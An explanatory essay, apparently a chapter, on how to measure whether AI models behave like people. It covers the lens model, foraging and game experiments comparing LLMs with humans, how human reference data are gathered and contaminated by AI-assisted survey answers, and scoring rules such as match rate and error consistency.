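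Ecological rationality favours correspondence with the environment over consistency. Bullock and Todd argue that consistency is at most a by-product of successful behaviour, since no animal has consistent preferences as its goal. They discuss probability matching, which means dividing choices in proportion to how often each one is rewarded. If one site yields food on 70% of visits and another on 30%, an animal that always goes to the better site finds food 70% of the time. One that splits its visits 70 to 30 finds it only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time. People often split their choices too, and many psychologists have called this irrational. Behavioural ecologists look instead for environments in which splitting is beneficial. Competition may create such an environment, because each visitor to a crowded rich site may get less food than a visitor to a quiet poor one.

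*Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025) observes that most language-model benchmarks measure correspondence by comparing answers with known facts, and that no large benchmark was then devoted to coherence. A few months later, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that covers rationality in both thinking and action. Neither correspondence nor coherence measures how closely a model agrees with people.

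### Comparing two judges with the lens model

Brunswik's followers found a way to measure correspondence and trace where it comes from. In his lens model, a judge infers a fact from cues, as the banana shopper did from colour. Suppose a supermarket buyer estimates the sugar content of bananas from photographs, and a laboratory then measures it. An analyst records the colour, spots and size of each banana and fits two linear formulas to these cues. One formula predicts the measured sugar as well as possible, and the other predicts the buyer's estimates. The lens model equation is

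$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$ is the buyer's achievement, the correlation between the estimates and the measured sugar.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the measured sugar and the first formula's predictions.
- $R_s$ is the buyer's consistency, the correlation between the estimates and the second formula's predictions.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the buyer gives the cues the same relative weights as the best formula does.
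- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above 0 if the buyer notices something informative that the formulas miss, such as bruises.

With $R_e = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.9$, $G = 0.95$ and $C = 0$, achievement is $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.684$. If $C$ were 0.3, the second term would add $0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.436 = 0.078$ and raise achievement to 0.762.

Now a vision model estimates the sugar from the same photographs. $R_e$ stays at 0.8, because it depends only on the bananas and the recorded cues. The model is almost perfectly consistent, with $R_s = 0.99$, but it relies too much on size, so $G$ is only 0.864. With $C = 0$ again, its achievement is $0.864 \times 0.8 \times 0.99 = 0.684$, the same as the buyer's. The buyer would improve most by being more consistent, while the model would improve most by weighting the cues better.

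The equation can also measure how closely the two judges agree, if the analyst replaces the measured sugar with the buyer's estimates. If the predictions of the buyer's and the model's formulas correlate at 0.9, and the parts of the judges' estimates that the formulas leave unexplained are unrelated to each other, the two sets of estimates correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.80$. Agreement therefore falls if the judges weigh the cues differently or if either judge is inconsistent.

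All of this describes judges in one environment, where a fixed habit may happen to work well. To find out whether a judge adapts, a researcher has to change the environment and check whether the judge's behaviour changes too.

### When to leave a patch

Foraging is a convenient test because the best behaviour is known. An animal feeding in a patch that gradually runs out, such as a berry bush, has to decide when to move on. Under the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, the animal does best to leave when the patch's current yield falls below the average yield of the whole environment (*Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, 2020). That average includes the time spent travelling.

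Suppose every patch yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries in successive time steps and then nothing.

| Steps in the patch | Berries collected | Berries per step, travel time 2 | Berries per step, travel time 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 18 | 4.50 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 24 | **4.80** | 2.18 |
| 4 | 28 | 4.67 | **2.33** |
| 5 | 30 | 4.29 | 2.31 |

If the next patch is 2 steps away, it is best to stay for 3 steps, because a fourth would bring only 4 berries, less than the average of 4.8 per step. If the next patch is 8 steps away, the longer trip lowers the average, so a fourth step is worth taking.

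An agent that always stays 3 steps looks perfectly adapted when the travel time is 2. When the travel time is 8, it still earns 94% of the maximum, so its score barely shows that it has failed to adapt. Its behaviour shows this more clearly, because it still stays 3 steps.

People do not always follow the theorem. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) notes that many animals, including humans, have foraged optimally in experiments, but that people also sometimes stay too long. Nora Harhen and Aaron Bornstein (2023) attribute the overstaying to the way people learn the structure of their environment and plan accordingly. If people stayed 4 steps when the travel time was 2 and 5 steps when it was 8, an agent that always stayed 4 steps would match them in the first environment but not the second. An agent that followed the theorem would match them in neither,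 but would lengthen its stay by one step, as they do. An evaluation should report both the behaviour in each environment and the change between them, because the two measures favour different agents.

*CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, includes a foraging task. The idea of foraging also applies to searches for things other than food, such as searches of memory. People asked to name as many animals as they can often list several of one kind, such as pets, before moving on to another, such as sea creatures. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reviews evidence that this is a form of foraging, in which people leave a group of memories as it runs out.

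Other experiments change the rules instead of the distances. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct responses switched without warning. In sessions labelled "inference present", both people and language models were almost always wrong on the first trial after the switch. On the next trial, after a single error, people were right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%.

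Groups of models adapted less well than groups of people in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), where each group played five coordination games in a row. When the feedback included the direction of the error, human groups needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game. The trends for the model groups ranged from 0.4 fewer rounds per game to 0.3 more, and none was clearly different from zero.

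### Better decisions by other means

Models can also succeed where people struggle, while learning differently from them. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people at two Chinese universities on three standard tasks, with 120 people per task.

The first was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay well at once but carry penalties heavy enough to make them worse in the long run than the other two, which pay less at once. All five models beat the people, by 1.1 to 2.5 standard deviations. In the last ten rounds, people still drew from a bad deck 38% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two good decks pay equally well in the long run, and people used them about equally. Claude drew from the one with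 rare penalties 88% of the time, while OpenAI's o4-mini drew from the one with frequent small penalties 80% of the time.

Li and colleagues fitted a learning formula in which past results lose a fixed share of their weight every round. With the average human value, a result from ten rounds ago keeps about 3% of its weight, compared with about 21% to 88% for the models. This may be partly because the models received a written list of all their earlier choices and results before each choice, whereas people saw a results page with the round's score and their running total. In Simon's terms, the experiment set a looser limit on the models' memory.

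The second task shows that whether behaviour is adaptive depends on the goal. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet a share of their points on the colour of that box. People bet around 25% when the boxes were split 6 to 4, and more as the split became more uneven. The models adjusted their bets much less. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the split, and they had the highest scores.

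A player who wants the highest average score should always bet the maximum of 95% on the more common colour, even though this looks like a failure to adapt. However, one wrong guess then wipes out nearly all the player's points. A player who wants steady long-run growth should follow the Kelly criterion, a standard result in betting theory, and bet 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1. People's bets followed this pattern more closely than the models' bets did. The instructions were to maximise points, which favours the models' approach, but people may have played with the caution that serves them well with their own money.

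In the third task, players had to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. Four of the five models made more correct matches than people. Those four erred mostly by sticking to the old rule, while people's errors were mostly random slips.

### Adapting to an opponent

Repeated games test whether a player adapts to someone else's habits. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots. The first bot usually repeated a winning move and, after a loss, usually switched to the move that beats its last one. The second usually repeated a losing move and switched after a win. People in an earlier study beat the first bot by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by an average of 4.5 wins and lost to the second by 6.4.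 People changed their pattern of play to suit the bot, but after a loss the models mostly switched to the move that their last one would have beaten, whichever bot they faced. Each model played each bot only three times, so the averages are rough.

Zheng and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation makes more sense if the players are likely to meet again. When another round was impossible, people cooperated 9% of the time. This rose to 27% when the chance of another round was 50%, and to 38% when it was 75%. The models averaged 33%, 38% and 38% in the same conditions.

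At a 75% chance of another round, the models' average cooperation rate matches the human average, but the averages don't describe the individual models well. Claude 3.5 cooperated almost every time in all three conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. Averaging a player who always cooperates with one who never does can produce a rate close to the human one, even though neither player responds to the chance of another round.

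Newer models are much better at exploiting an opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used data from 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against bots. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against bots with fixed habits and found their patterns sooner. A smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, had a win rate that fell as the games went on. An AI system then searched for short programs that predict each player's moves. The program it chose for people tracks how often the opponent has played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracks which move the opponent tends to play after each of its previous moves.

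In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied how deeply the opponent reasoned about the player. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. With each step up in the opponent's depth of reasoning, people's average score per round fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06.

Language models can therefore lose the rigidity that Zheng and colleagues found without becoming human-like. GPT-5 adapts best to the opponents that give people the most trouble. This improves its success, but it is a new difference from people if the measure is agreement.

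A model can also match people on one overall figure while choosing in a different way. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people on a series of choices between a sure amount and a gamble. GPT-4.1, the newest of the four, gambled about as often as people did, unlike the older models. But it was less averse to losses and more predictable in its choices than people were.

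### A learner trained on realistic problems

Unlike these language models, the learner that Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) built in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* was designed to explain human behaviour. They wanted to know how much of that behaviour would appear in a system that had adapted only to realistic problems.

Jagadish and colleagues tried to overcome a weakness in each of two older theories. Rational analysis needs a formal description of the environment, which is hard to write for complicated environments, and ecological rationality needs a researcher to invent each heuristic by hand. The team instead had a language model, Claude 2, write thousands of small prediction problems. It first proposed quantities that go together, such as calorie intake and weight, and then gave plausible values for them. The team compared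 the statistics of these problems with those of real datasets. They then trained a neural network on the problems, so that it learned to infer a new relationship from a few examples. They call the result Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI).

About 75% of the generated relationships between two quantities were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards. Like people, ERMI learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, with an average squared error of 0.53 against 0.93. The team compared ERMI with a similar learner trained on problems that followed researchers' own assumptions. In one experiment, people had looked at scattered points and drawn the curve they thought lay behind them. ERMI predicted these drawings more accurately than the other learner, with a squared error of 0.017 against 0.026 within the range of the points and 0.022 against 0.042 beyond it. The two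 learners were otherwise alike, so their training problems probably account for much of the difference.

The evidence was weaker in some of the 15 experiments. When people sorted objects into categories, ERMI best described an estimated 43% of the people, but an older rational model best described 41%. ERMI did better on choices between two options, best describing 63% of people when the options had four attributes and 73% when they had two.

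The choice experiments also tested adaptation. People who know which attributes matter most, but not whether more of each is better, tend to decide on a single attribute. People who know the direction but not the importance tend to weigh all attributes equally. ERMI's strategy changed in the same way when its training problems changed. The comparison learner's strategy also changed this way, so the result does not show that realistic problems are necessary.

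It's also uncertain whether ERMI has adapted to the world or to people's descriptions of it. Claude 2 learned from human writing, and it may favour rising lines because people find them natural to write about. Comparing with real datasets reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since people also choose which data to collect. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may already reflect human limits.

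### When "adaptive" explains too much

A behaviour may suit an environment that no longer exists. A strong taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, but harms many of them now that it is plentiful. Bullock and Todd say that mental habits are usually adapted to past environments, about which researchers know little. They propose inferring those environments from present behaviour, then using them to predict behaviour. They admit that this is circular, but argue that the circularity is harmless because each round produces new hypotheses to test. This defence works only if researchers test the hypotheses on behaviour that they did not use to infer the environment. ERMI partly meets this condition, because its makers generated the problems before comparing ERMI with people's choices.

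A related danger is to call a behaviour adaptive only after seeing that people do it. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, describes human play in games as the classically rational choice plus a correction, and attributes the correction to limited computation. The correction includes, by definition, every systematic departure from the classical choice, so under this definition alone no human choice could count against the theory. Teo recognises this and relies on a further claim, that the correction varies predictably with circumstances. Teo proposes four tests of this claim but reports no new data.

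An evaluation that counted every human habit as adaptive would measure only agreement with whatever people do. To avoid this, a researcher should state the goal, environment and limits in advance and derive a prediction that could fail.

In the berry-patch example, the theorem implies that people who stay 4 steps when the travel time is 2 are staying too long. A defender of this behaviour could reply that walking is tiring, so each trip takes effort worth some number of berries. Any value between 4 and 16 berries would make 4 steps the best stay. This alone does not justify the behaviour, because the defender chose the value to fit it. But the same range also implies that people should stay 5 steps when the travel time is 8, provided that the longer trip is at least as tiring. If they stay only 4, effort of this kind does not explain their behaviour.

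## Collecting the human reference data

To score a model on its agreement with people, a researcher first needs a record of what people do. Whoever collects it must decide who takes part, how many people see each item, what they see, how they answer and whether to combine their answers. These decisions can change which model later looks more human-like.

Many benchmark makers collect no human data, or describe it too briefly to be useful. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants.

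### Official labels and people's answers

To compare people's answers with the official labels, Ying and colleagues drew 30 items at random from each of the nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and the beliefs of characters in a story. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and collected 2,685 answers. Participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100, for example from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic", rather than by picking an option. They then rated their confidence on a second scale. If a question had several possible answers, each had its own slider.

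The team then converted the slider ratings back into choices. On a yes-or-no question, a person counted as agreeing with the official label if their slider was on the same side of 50. On a question with several sliders, the highest one counted as the person's answer. Agreement averaged 69.7%, ranging from 45% on a social support task to 88% on simple ethical questions.

In the social support task, people judged whether a remark was supportive, neutral or unsupportive. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100 for support, and most ratings were between 50 and 100. A model that called this remark unsupportive would gain a mark for accuracy while disagreeing with most people. (Ying and colleagues describe the 45% as below chance, which they put at 50%. With three categories,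 random answers would match the label about a third of the time, so people did somewhat better than chance.)

The same 70% average agreement can arise whether the most common human answer matches every label or only some of them, so it does not show that 30% of the labels are wrong. If 70% of people agreed with the label on every item, the most common answer would match every label. If everyone agreed with the label on 70% of the items and nobody did on the rest, it would match only 70% of the labels. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless answers or from the conversion, which counts a support rating of 66 as neutral and 67 as supportive.

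Besides using human labels and realistic tasks, Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the whole distribution of people's answers, letting each person give a graded answer, and basing the tasks on a theory of the ability being tested. Their cautionary example is tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. Many AI benchmarks rely on the Sally-Anne test, in which a child predicts where Sally will look for an object that Anne moved while Sally was away. A review of research on children found 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind, so even excellent human data on the Sally-Anne test would cover only a small part of the ability.

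### What a majority vote hides

Benchmark makers often combine several people's answers into one label by majority vote. The vote hides how much the answers varied, and why.

People sometimes disagree. In 2015 a photograph known as The Dress spread online because some people saw a blue and black dress and others saw a white and gold one. Ying and colleagues point out that averaging everyone's answers would make people look very uncertain, even though each person was quite sure of what they saw.

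In other cases, each person is unsure. Someone who looks at a blurred photograph of an animal might put the slider for "dog" at 50 because it could equally well be a fox. If ten people do this, their average rating is 50, the same as if five had answered 0 and five had answered 100. The individual ratings distinguish these cases, and the confidence ratings help distinguish people who are unsure from people who are confident in a middle rating. Ying and colleagues found that people were often very confident about a rating in the middle of the scale. For example, someone might be certain that a remark is mildly supportive.

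People may also understand the question differently. In one of the study's stories, an alien mentions another race on Earth that humans have never noticed. The question asks whether humans can "not see" this race because of the colours of its skin, and people's answers split between two readings. The negative wording may be part of the cause, since "yes" could mean either that humans can see the race or that they can't. The ratings then form two clusters, much as they would for the dress, and people in both clusters may be confident. Sliders and confidence ratings alone therefore can't separate real disagreement from a confusing question. A researcher could reword the question and check whether the clusters merge.

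How a human-like model should answer depends on why people's answers vary. A model that stands in for a whole population should describe The Dress as blue and black in some runs and white and gold in others, confidently each time. A model that answered "I can't tell" in every run would match the average but resemble hardly anyone. Ying and colleagues add that a model simulating a single person should be consistent from one question to the next, because one person's errors tend to be correlated. To check this, a researcher needs each participant's full set of answers, not just the majority label for each question.

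The number of people matters too. Ying and colleagues had 22 answers per item for dark humour but only 4 for stories about ambiguous social situations. Suppose 60% of a population would call a certain remark ironic. The probability that most of a random group of five would say it is not ironic is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k} = 0.32.$$

With 25 people, the probability is still 0.15. A model could therefore lose marks for giving the answer most people would give, because most of the five people the benchmark maker asked happened to answer differently.

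### Whose behaviour counts

Larger samples do not help if they come from the wrong population. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) criticised behavioural scientists for making broad claims about human psychology from samples of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

Samples recruited online can also be unrepresentative. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report that Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States, 54,000 in the United Kingdom and 13,000 in Canada. They opened a survey to anyone available in the three countries, without quotas, and 71% of the 2,500 participants lived in the United Kingdom. People who had completed fewer than 100 earlier studies were underrepresented in all three countries. Using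 this sample as the human reference would mostly mean comparing models with UK residents who have taken part in many studies.

Suppose 70% of people in one country think it is acceptable to eat on a bus, but only 30% in another do. If 80% of the sample comes from the first country, 62% of the pooled answers are "acceptable", so "acceptable" becomes the human answer. A model that answers "unacceptable" loses a mark even though it agrees with most people in the second country.

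Language models also match some populations better than others. Atari, Xue and colleagues gave psychological tasks to an earlier generation of models in *Which Humans?* and found that the models' answers were most like those of people from WEIRD societies. The resemblance fell steeply with cultural distance from these societies (r = −0.70).

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had already rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. The models estimated the average rating in each society. Their estimates made societies look too similar, with differences less than half as large as the real ones on average. The models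 were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model, though it was higher for kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language instead of English helped only a little.

All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Most of this pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how typical each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied across scenarios. Development itself may therefore not be the cause, but the models' estimates are still less accurate for less developed societies.

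Models also do not simply answer like Americans. When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, the models' answers were very close to the models' own estimates for the United States, but not especially close to what people there had actually said. When the 90 societies were ranked by how close people's actual answers were to the models' answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes a different test, in which models had to answer as a "typical person". Their answers fell among those of the Catholic countries of Europe on a widely used map of cultural values, and varied much less than people's.

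Some newer collections of human data cover more of the world. Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues assembled from hundreds of experiments, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people and includes details such as age and nationality. *BehaviorBench* (2026) draws on economic games with players from more than 50 countries and a personality test with about a million respondents from 158 countries. These samples are not necessarily representative, since people who choose to take a personality test online may differ from others in their country. But if the records include nationality, a researcher can calculate a separate agreement score for each country instead of a single score for all humans.

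The right reference population depends on the purpose of the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The reason given is that many real situations call for knowledge that people acquire through education. This sample makes sense for measuring general ability, but it would be a bad choice for a company that wants to know whether its simulated patients misunderstand prescriptions as real ones do, because real patients include people who left school early.

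### Giving people and models the same task

Burnell and colleagues also recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Kang and colleagues measured how much such details can matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. One hundred people answered online under four conditions, which varied how long they saw the image and whether they knew the question beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

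| Time to view the image | Question only after the image | Question also before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

The team tested 20 models on the same questions, and 13 beat the people who had a brief glimpse and learned the question afterwards. Only 6 beat the people who knew the question and took their time. Seven models beat only the first group, so a developer could call them better or worse than people, depending on which group supplied the human score. Yet Kang and colleagues found that only one of the 101 benchmark reports stated a time limit for the human participants.

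The viewing conditions affect agreement as well as accuracy. Models that process the image separately from the question tended to miss the same items as people who saw the image only briefly, though the overlap was not much greater than accuracy alone would predict. Models that process the two together made errors more like those of people who knew the question and looked for as long as they wanted. People in the silhouette experiment also saw each picture only briefly, so GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 might compare differently with people who had more time.

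Unlimited time doesn't always make the comparison fair. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large images. Its makers reported human accuracy of almost 99%, but people in Kang and colleagues' most favourable condition got only 61% right. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and fewer answer options. Their participants saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to make out. A model can then outperform people simply because it received a sharper picture. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in, or stating that the display limited the human score.

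Unequal conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. Ying and colleagues cite a case study by Andrew Lampinen (2024) on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". In the earlier research suggesting that language models handled these sentences less reliably than people, the people had received instructions and substantial training before the test, and the models had received none. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

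Translating an experiment into text can change what it measures. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue letters, and name the ink colour. They respond more slowly than when the word and ink match, because it is hard not to read the word. A text prompt that describes the word as "red" in blue ink already contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. *CogArena* avoids this by having AI agents do experiments in a web browser, with the same kind of screens, keys and time limits that people have online.

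Researchers who can't match the conditions can at least describe the differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers who give a human score should also report any important differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human score, they should explain why and offer another way to interpret the result.

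### AI answers in human data

Online studies now also risk collecting some answers from AI instead of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to screen out careless participants and simple bots.

This would corrupt the standard itself. Let $c$ be the share of answers in the human data that really come from AI, $a_h$ a model's agreement with real people, and $a_m$ its agreement with the AI answers. The agreement that a researcher observes is

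$$A = (1-c)\,a_h + c\,a_m.$$

If the model agrees with people 60% of the time and with the AI answers 90% of the time, a 1% share of AI answers in the reference data raises its score from 60% to 60.3%. A 41% share raises it to 72.3%, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that Westwood had shown what an agent can do, but not how many agents take part in real studies. An agent on a platform such as Prolific would also need a credible account history and would have to pass identity and device checks. They distinguished such agents from people who give an agent a survey link and from people who ask a chatbot for help with some answers. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but later measurements partly support their argument.

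In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people they met in person and on various AI agents. Some tests were useless because many real people failed them. The five best included instructions in transparent text, which a program can read but a person can't see, and an analysis of typing patterns. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one.

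The team then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not clearly different from the in-person group's. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

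The Mechanical Turk sample gave an average rating of 2.33 when asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. When Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

Sehgal and colleagues measured how often participants consult ChatGPT while taking part in studies. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used it at least weekly, with the workers' records of 712,930 completed studies. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they had done so in only 1% of the studies, and this share had not clearly risen in more than three years. More than half of these cases involved AI answers to subjective or personal questions, such as ones about attitudes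 or preferences, for which a human reference is most needed. The true share may be higher, because many of the workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

Other estimates are much higher for particular tasks and platforms. In a series of small surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. For now, the choice of platform probably matters more than any general figure for online research.

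Older data mostly avoid this problem, since few people had access to a capable chatbot before late 2022. But many of these data are public, and models may have learned them in training, so high agreement could partly reflect memorization. *CogArena* reduces this risk by generating new stimulus sequences each session for many of its tasks, while still taking its human baselines from earlier studies where it can.

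### Costs and remedies

Good human data are expensive, though often less so than one might expect. Ying and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, 50 answers to each of 500 questions, at half a minute per answer, would take about 208 hours and cost $3,125 before platform fees. Collecting the same data in ten countries would cost ten times as much, plus translation. Long or realistic tasks would cost far more, since having 50 employees each spend an afternoon on a single office task would take about as many hours as all 500 questions.

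One way to save money is to ask five people every question and recruit more only where they disagree. This works fairly well for finding the majority answer but tends to miss minority answers. If a fifth of the population disagrees with the rest, five randomly chosen people will all give the majority answer about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$). A researcher who wants the whole distribution of answers would do better to use fewer questions and ask more people each one.

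Checking whether participants used AI adds to the cost of collecting data, and reading their answers is not enough to tell. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports experiments in which existing detectors were hardly better than chance at recognising surveys that an AI agent had completed in the role of a particular person. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. They also tried asking participants not to use AI and blocking copy and paste, which reduced AI use but did not always improve the data.

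Sehgal and colleagues suggest tracking workers across studies, because 5% of the workers they observed accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Excluding those workers would have cut the rate of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Workers currently have little reason to stop, since researchers paid them in all 60 cases where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI and the researchers had made a decision about payment.

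## Scoring agreement with human answers

Researchers need a rule for scoring a model's answers against human answers. The simplest rule uses one human answer per question. More demanding rules also use information about which questions people get wrong, how their answers are distributed, or what each person did on each trial.

### Matching the most common answer

The match rate is the accuracy formula with the most common human answer in place of the correct one. Its baseline can be higher than the score from random guessing. Besides silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi used a test in which the model picks the odd one out of three numbered objects. Random guessing would match the most common human answer a third of the time, but that answer was object 1 in 39% of the items, so a model that always answers "1" scores 39%. Several small models scored little higher.

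More seriously, the match rate favours a system that never varies its answer. Suppose 60% of people call a remark supportive and 40% call it unsupportive. A system that always answers "supportive" matches the majority every time, while one that splits its answers as people do matches it only 60% of the time.

Some more elaborate scores have the same flaw. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, use a kind of Turing test that draws one answer from the model and one from a random person. The model wins if its answer is the more common of the two among people. If $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's share, the model's chance of winning is

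$$W = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} q_k\,p_l\,\mathbf{1}[p_k > p_l].$$

For the remark above, the system that always answers "supportive" wins whenever the person drawn said "unsupportive", which is 40% of the time. A second random person in the system's place would win only $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ of the time. Saxena and colleagues point out that this is how some models appear more human-like than people.

The match rate is still a reasonable measure if the goal is only to predict what most people will say. For example, a designer who wants to know how most travellers will interpret an airport sign doesn't need the model to reproduce the minority's confusion.

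### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues adapted error consistency from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that doctors and social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

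and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

Suppose a model and a person each classify 100 images.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 | 14 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 6 |

Out of 100 images, the model is right on 90 and the person on 80. They agree on 82, so $c_{obs} = 0.82$. Two independent observers with these accuracies would agree on $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ of the images. This gives $\kappa = 0.08/0.26 = 0.31$.

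The model could not have scored 1, because it made 10 errors and the person made 20. At best, all 10 of its errors would fall on images that the person also got wrong. The two would then agree on 90 images, and $\kappa$ would be $0.16/0.26 = 0.62$.

This cap makes it hard to compare models of different accuracy. Suppose a second model gets 80 images right, 70 of which the person also gets right, and shares 10 errors with the person. Its $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32 = 0.38$, which is higher than the first model's 0.31. But the first model reached half of its highest possible score, while the second reached only three eighths of its own.

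Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret the number. Imagine that on a share $s$ of the images the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, and that on the rest its errors are unrelated to the person's. If the person's accuracy is $p$, then

$$\kappa = s \times \frac{1-p^2-(1-p)^2}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

When the two accuracies are equal, the fraction is 1 and $\kappa$ is the share of copied results. For the first model the fraction is $0.32/0.26 = 1.23$, so its $\kappa$ of 0.31 corresponds to copying on 25% of the images. The second model, which is as accurate as the person, copies on 38%.

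Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time, because the fraction is then 1 whatever the model's accuracy. This makes $\kappa$ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the cap, so a model that is right on 90% of such images cannot score above 0.2.

A model that makes no errors has a $\kappa$ of 0 with anyone who makes errors, and $\kappa$ is undefined for two perfect observers because the formula divides by zero. The measure therefore stops working as models approach perfect accuracy on a test, and researchers need harder items.

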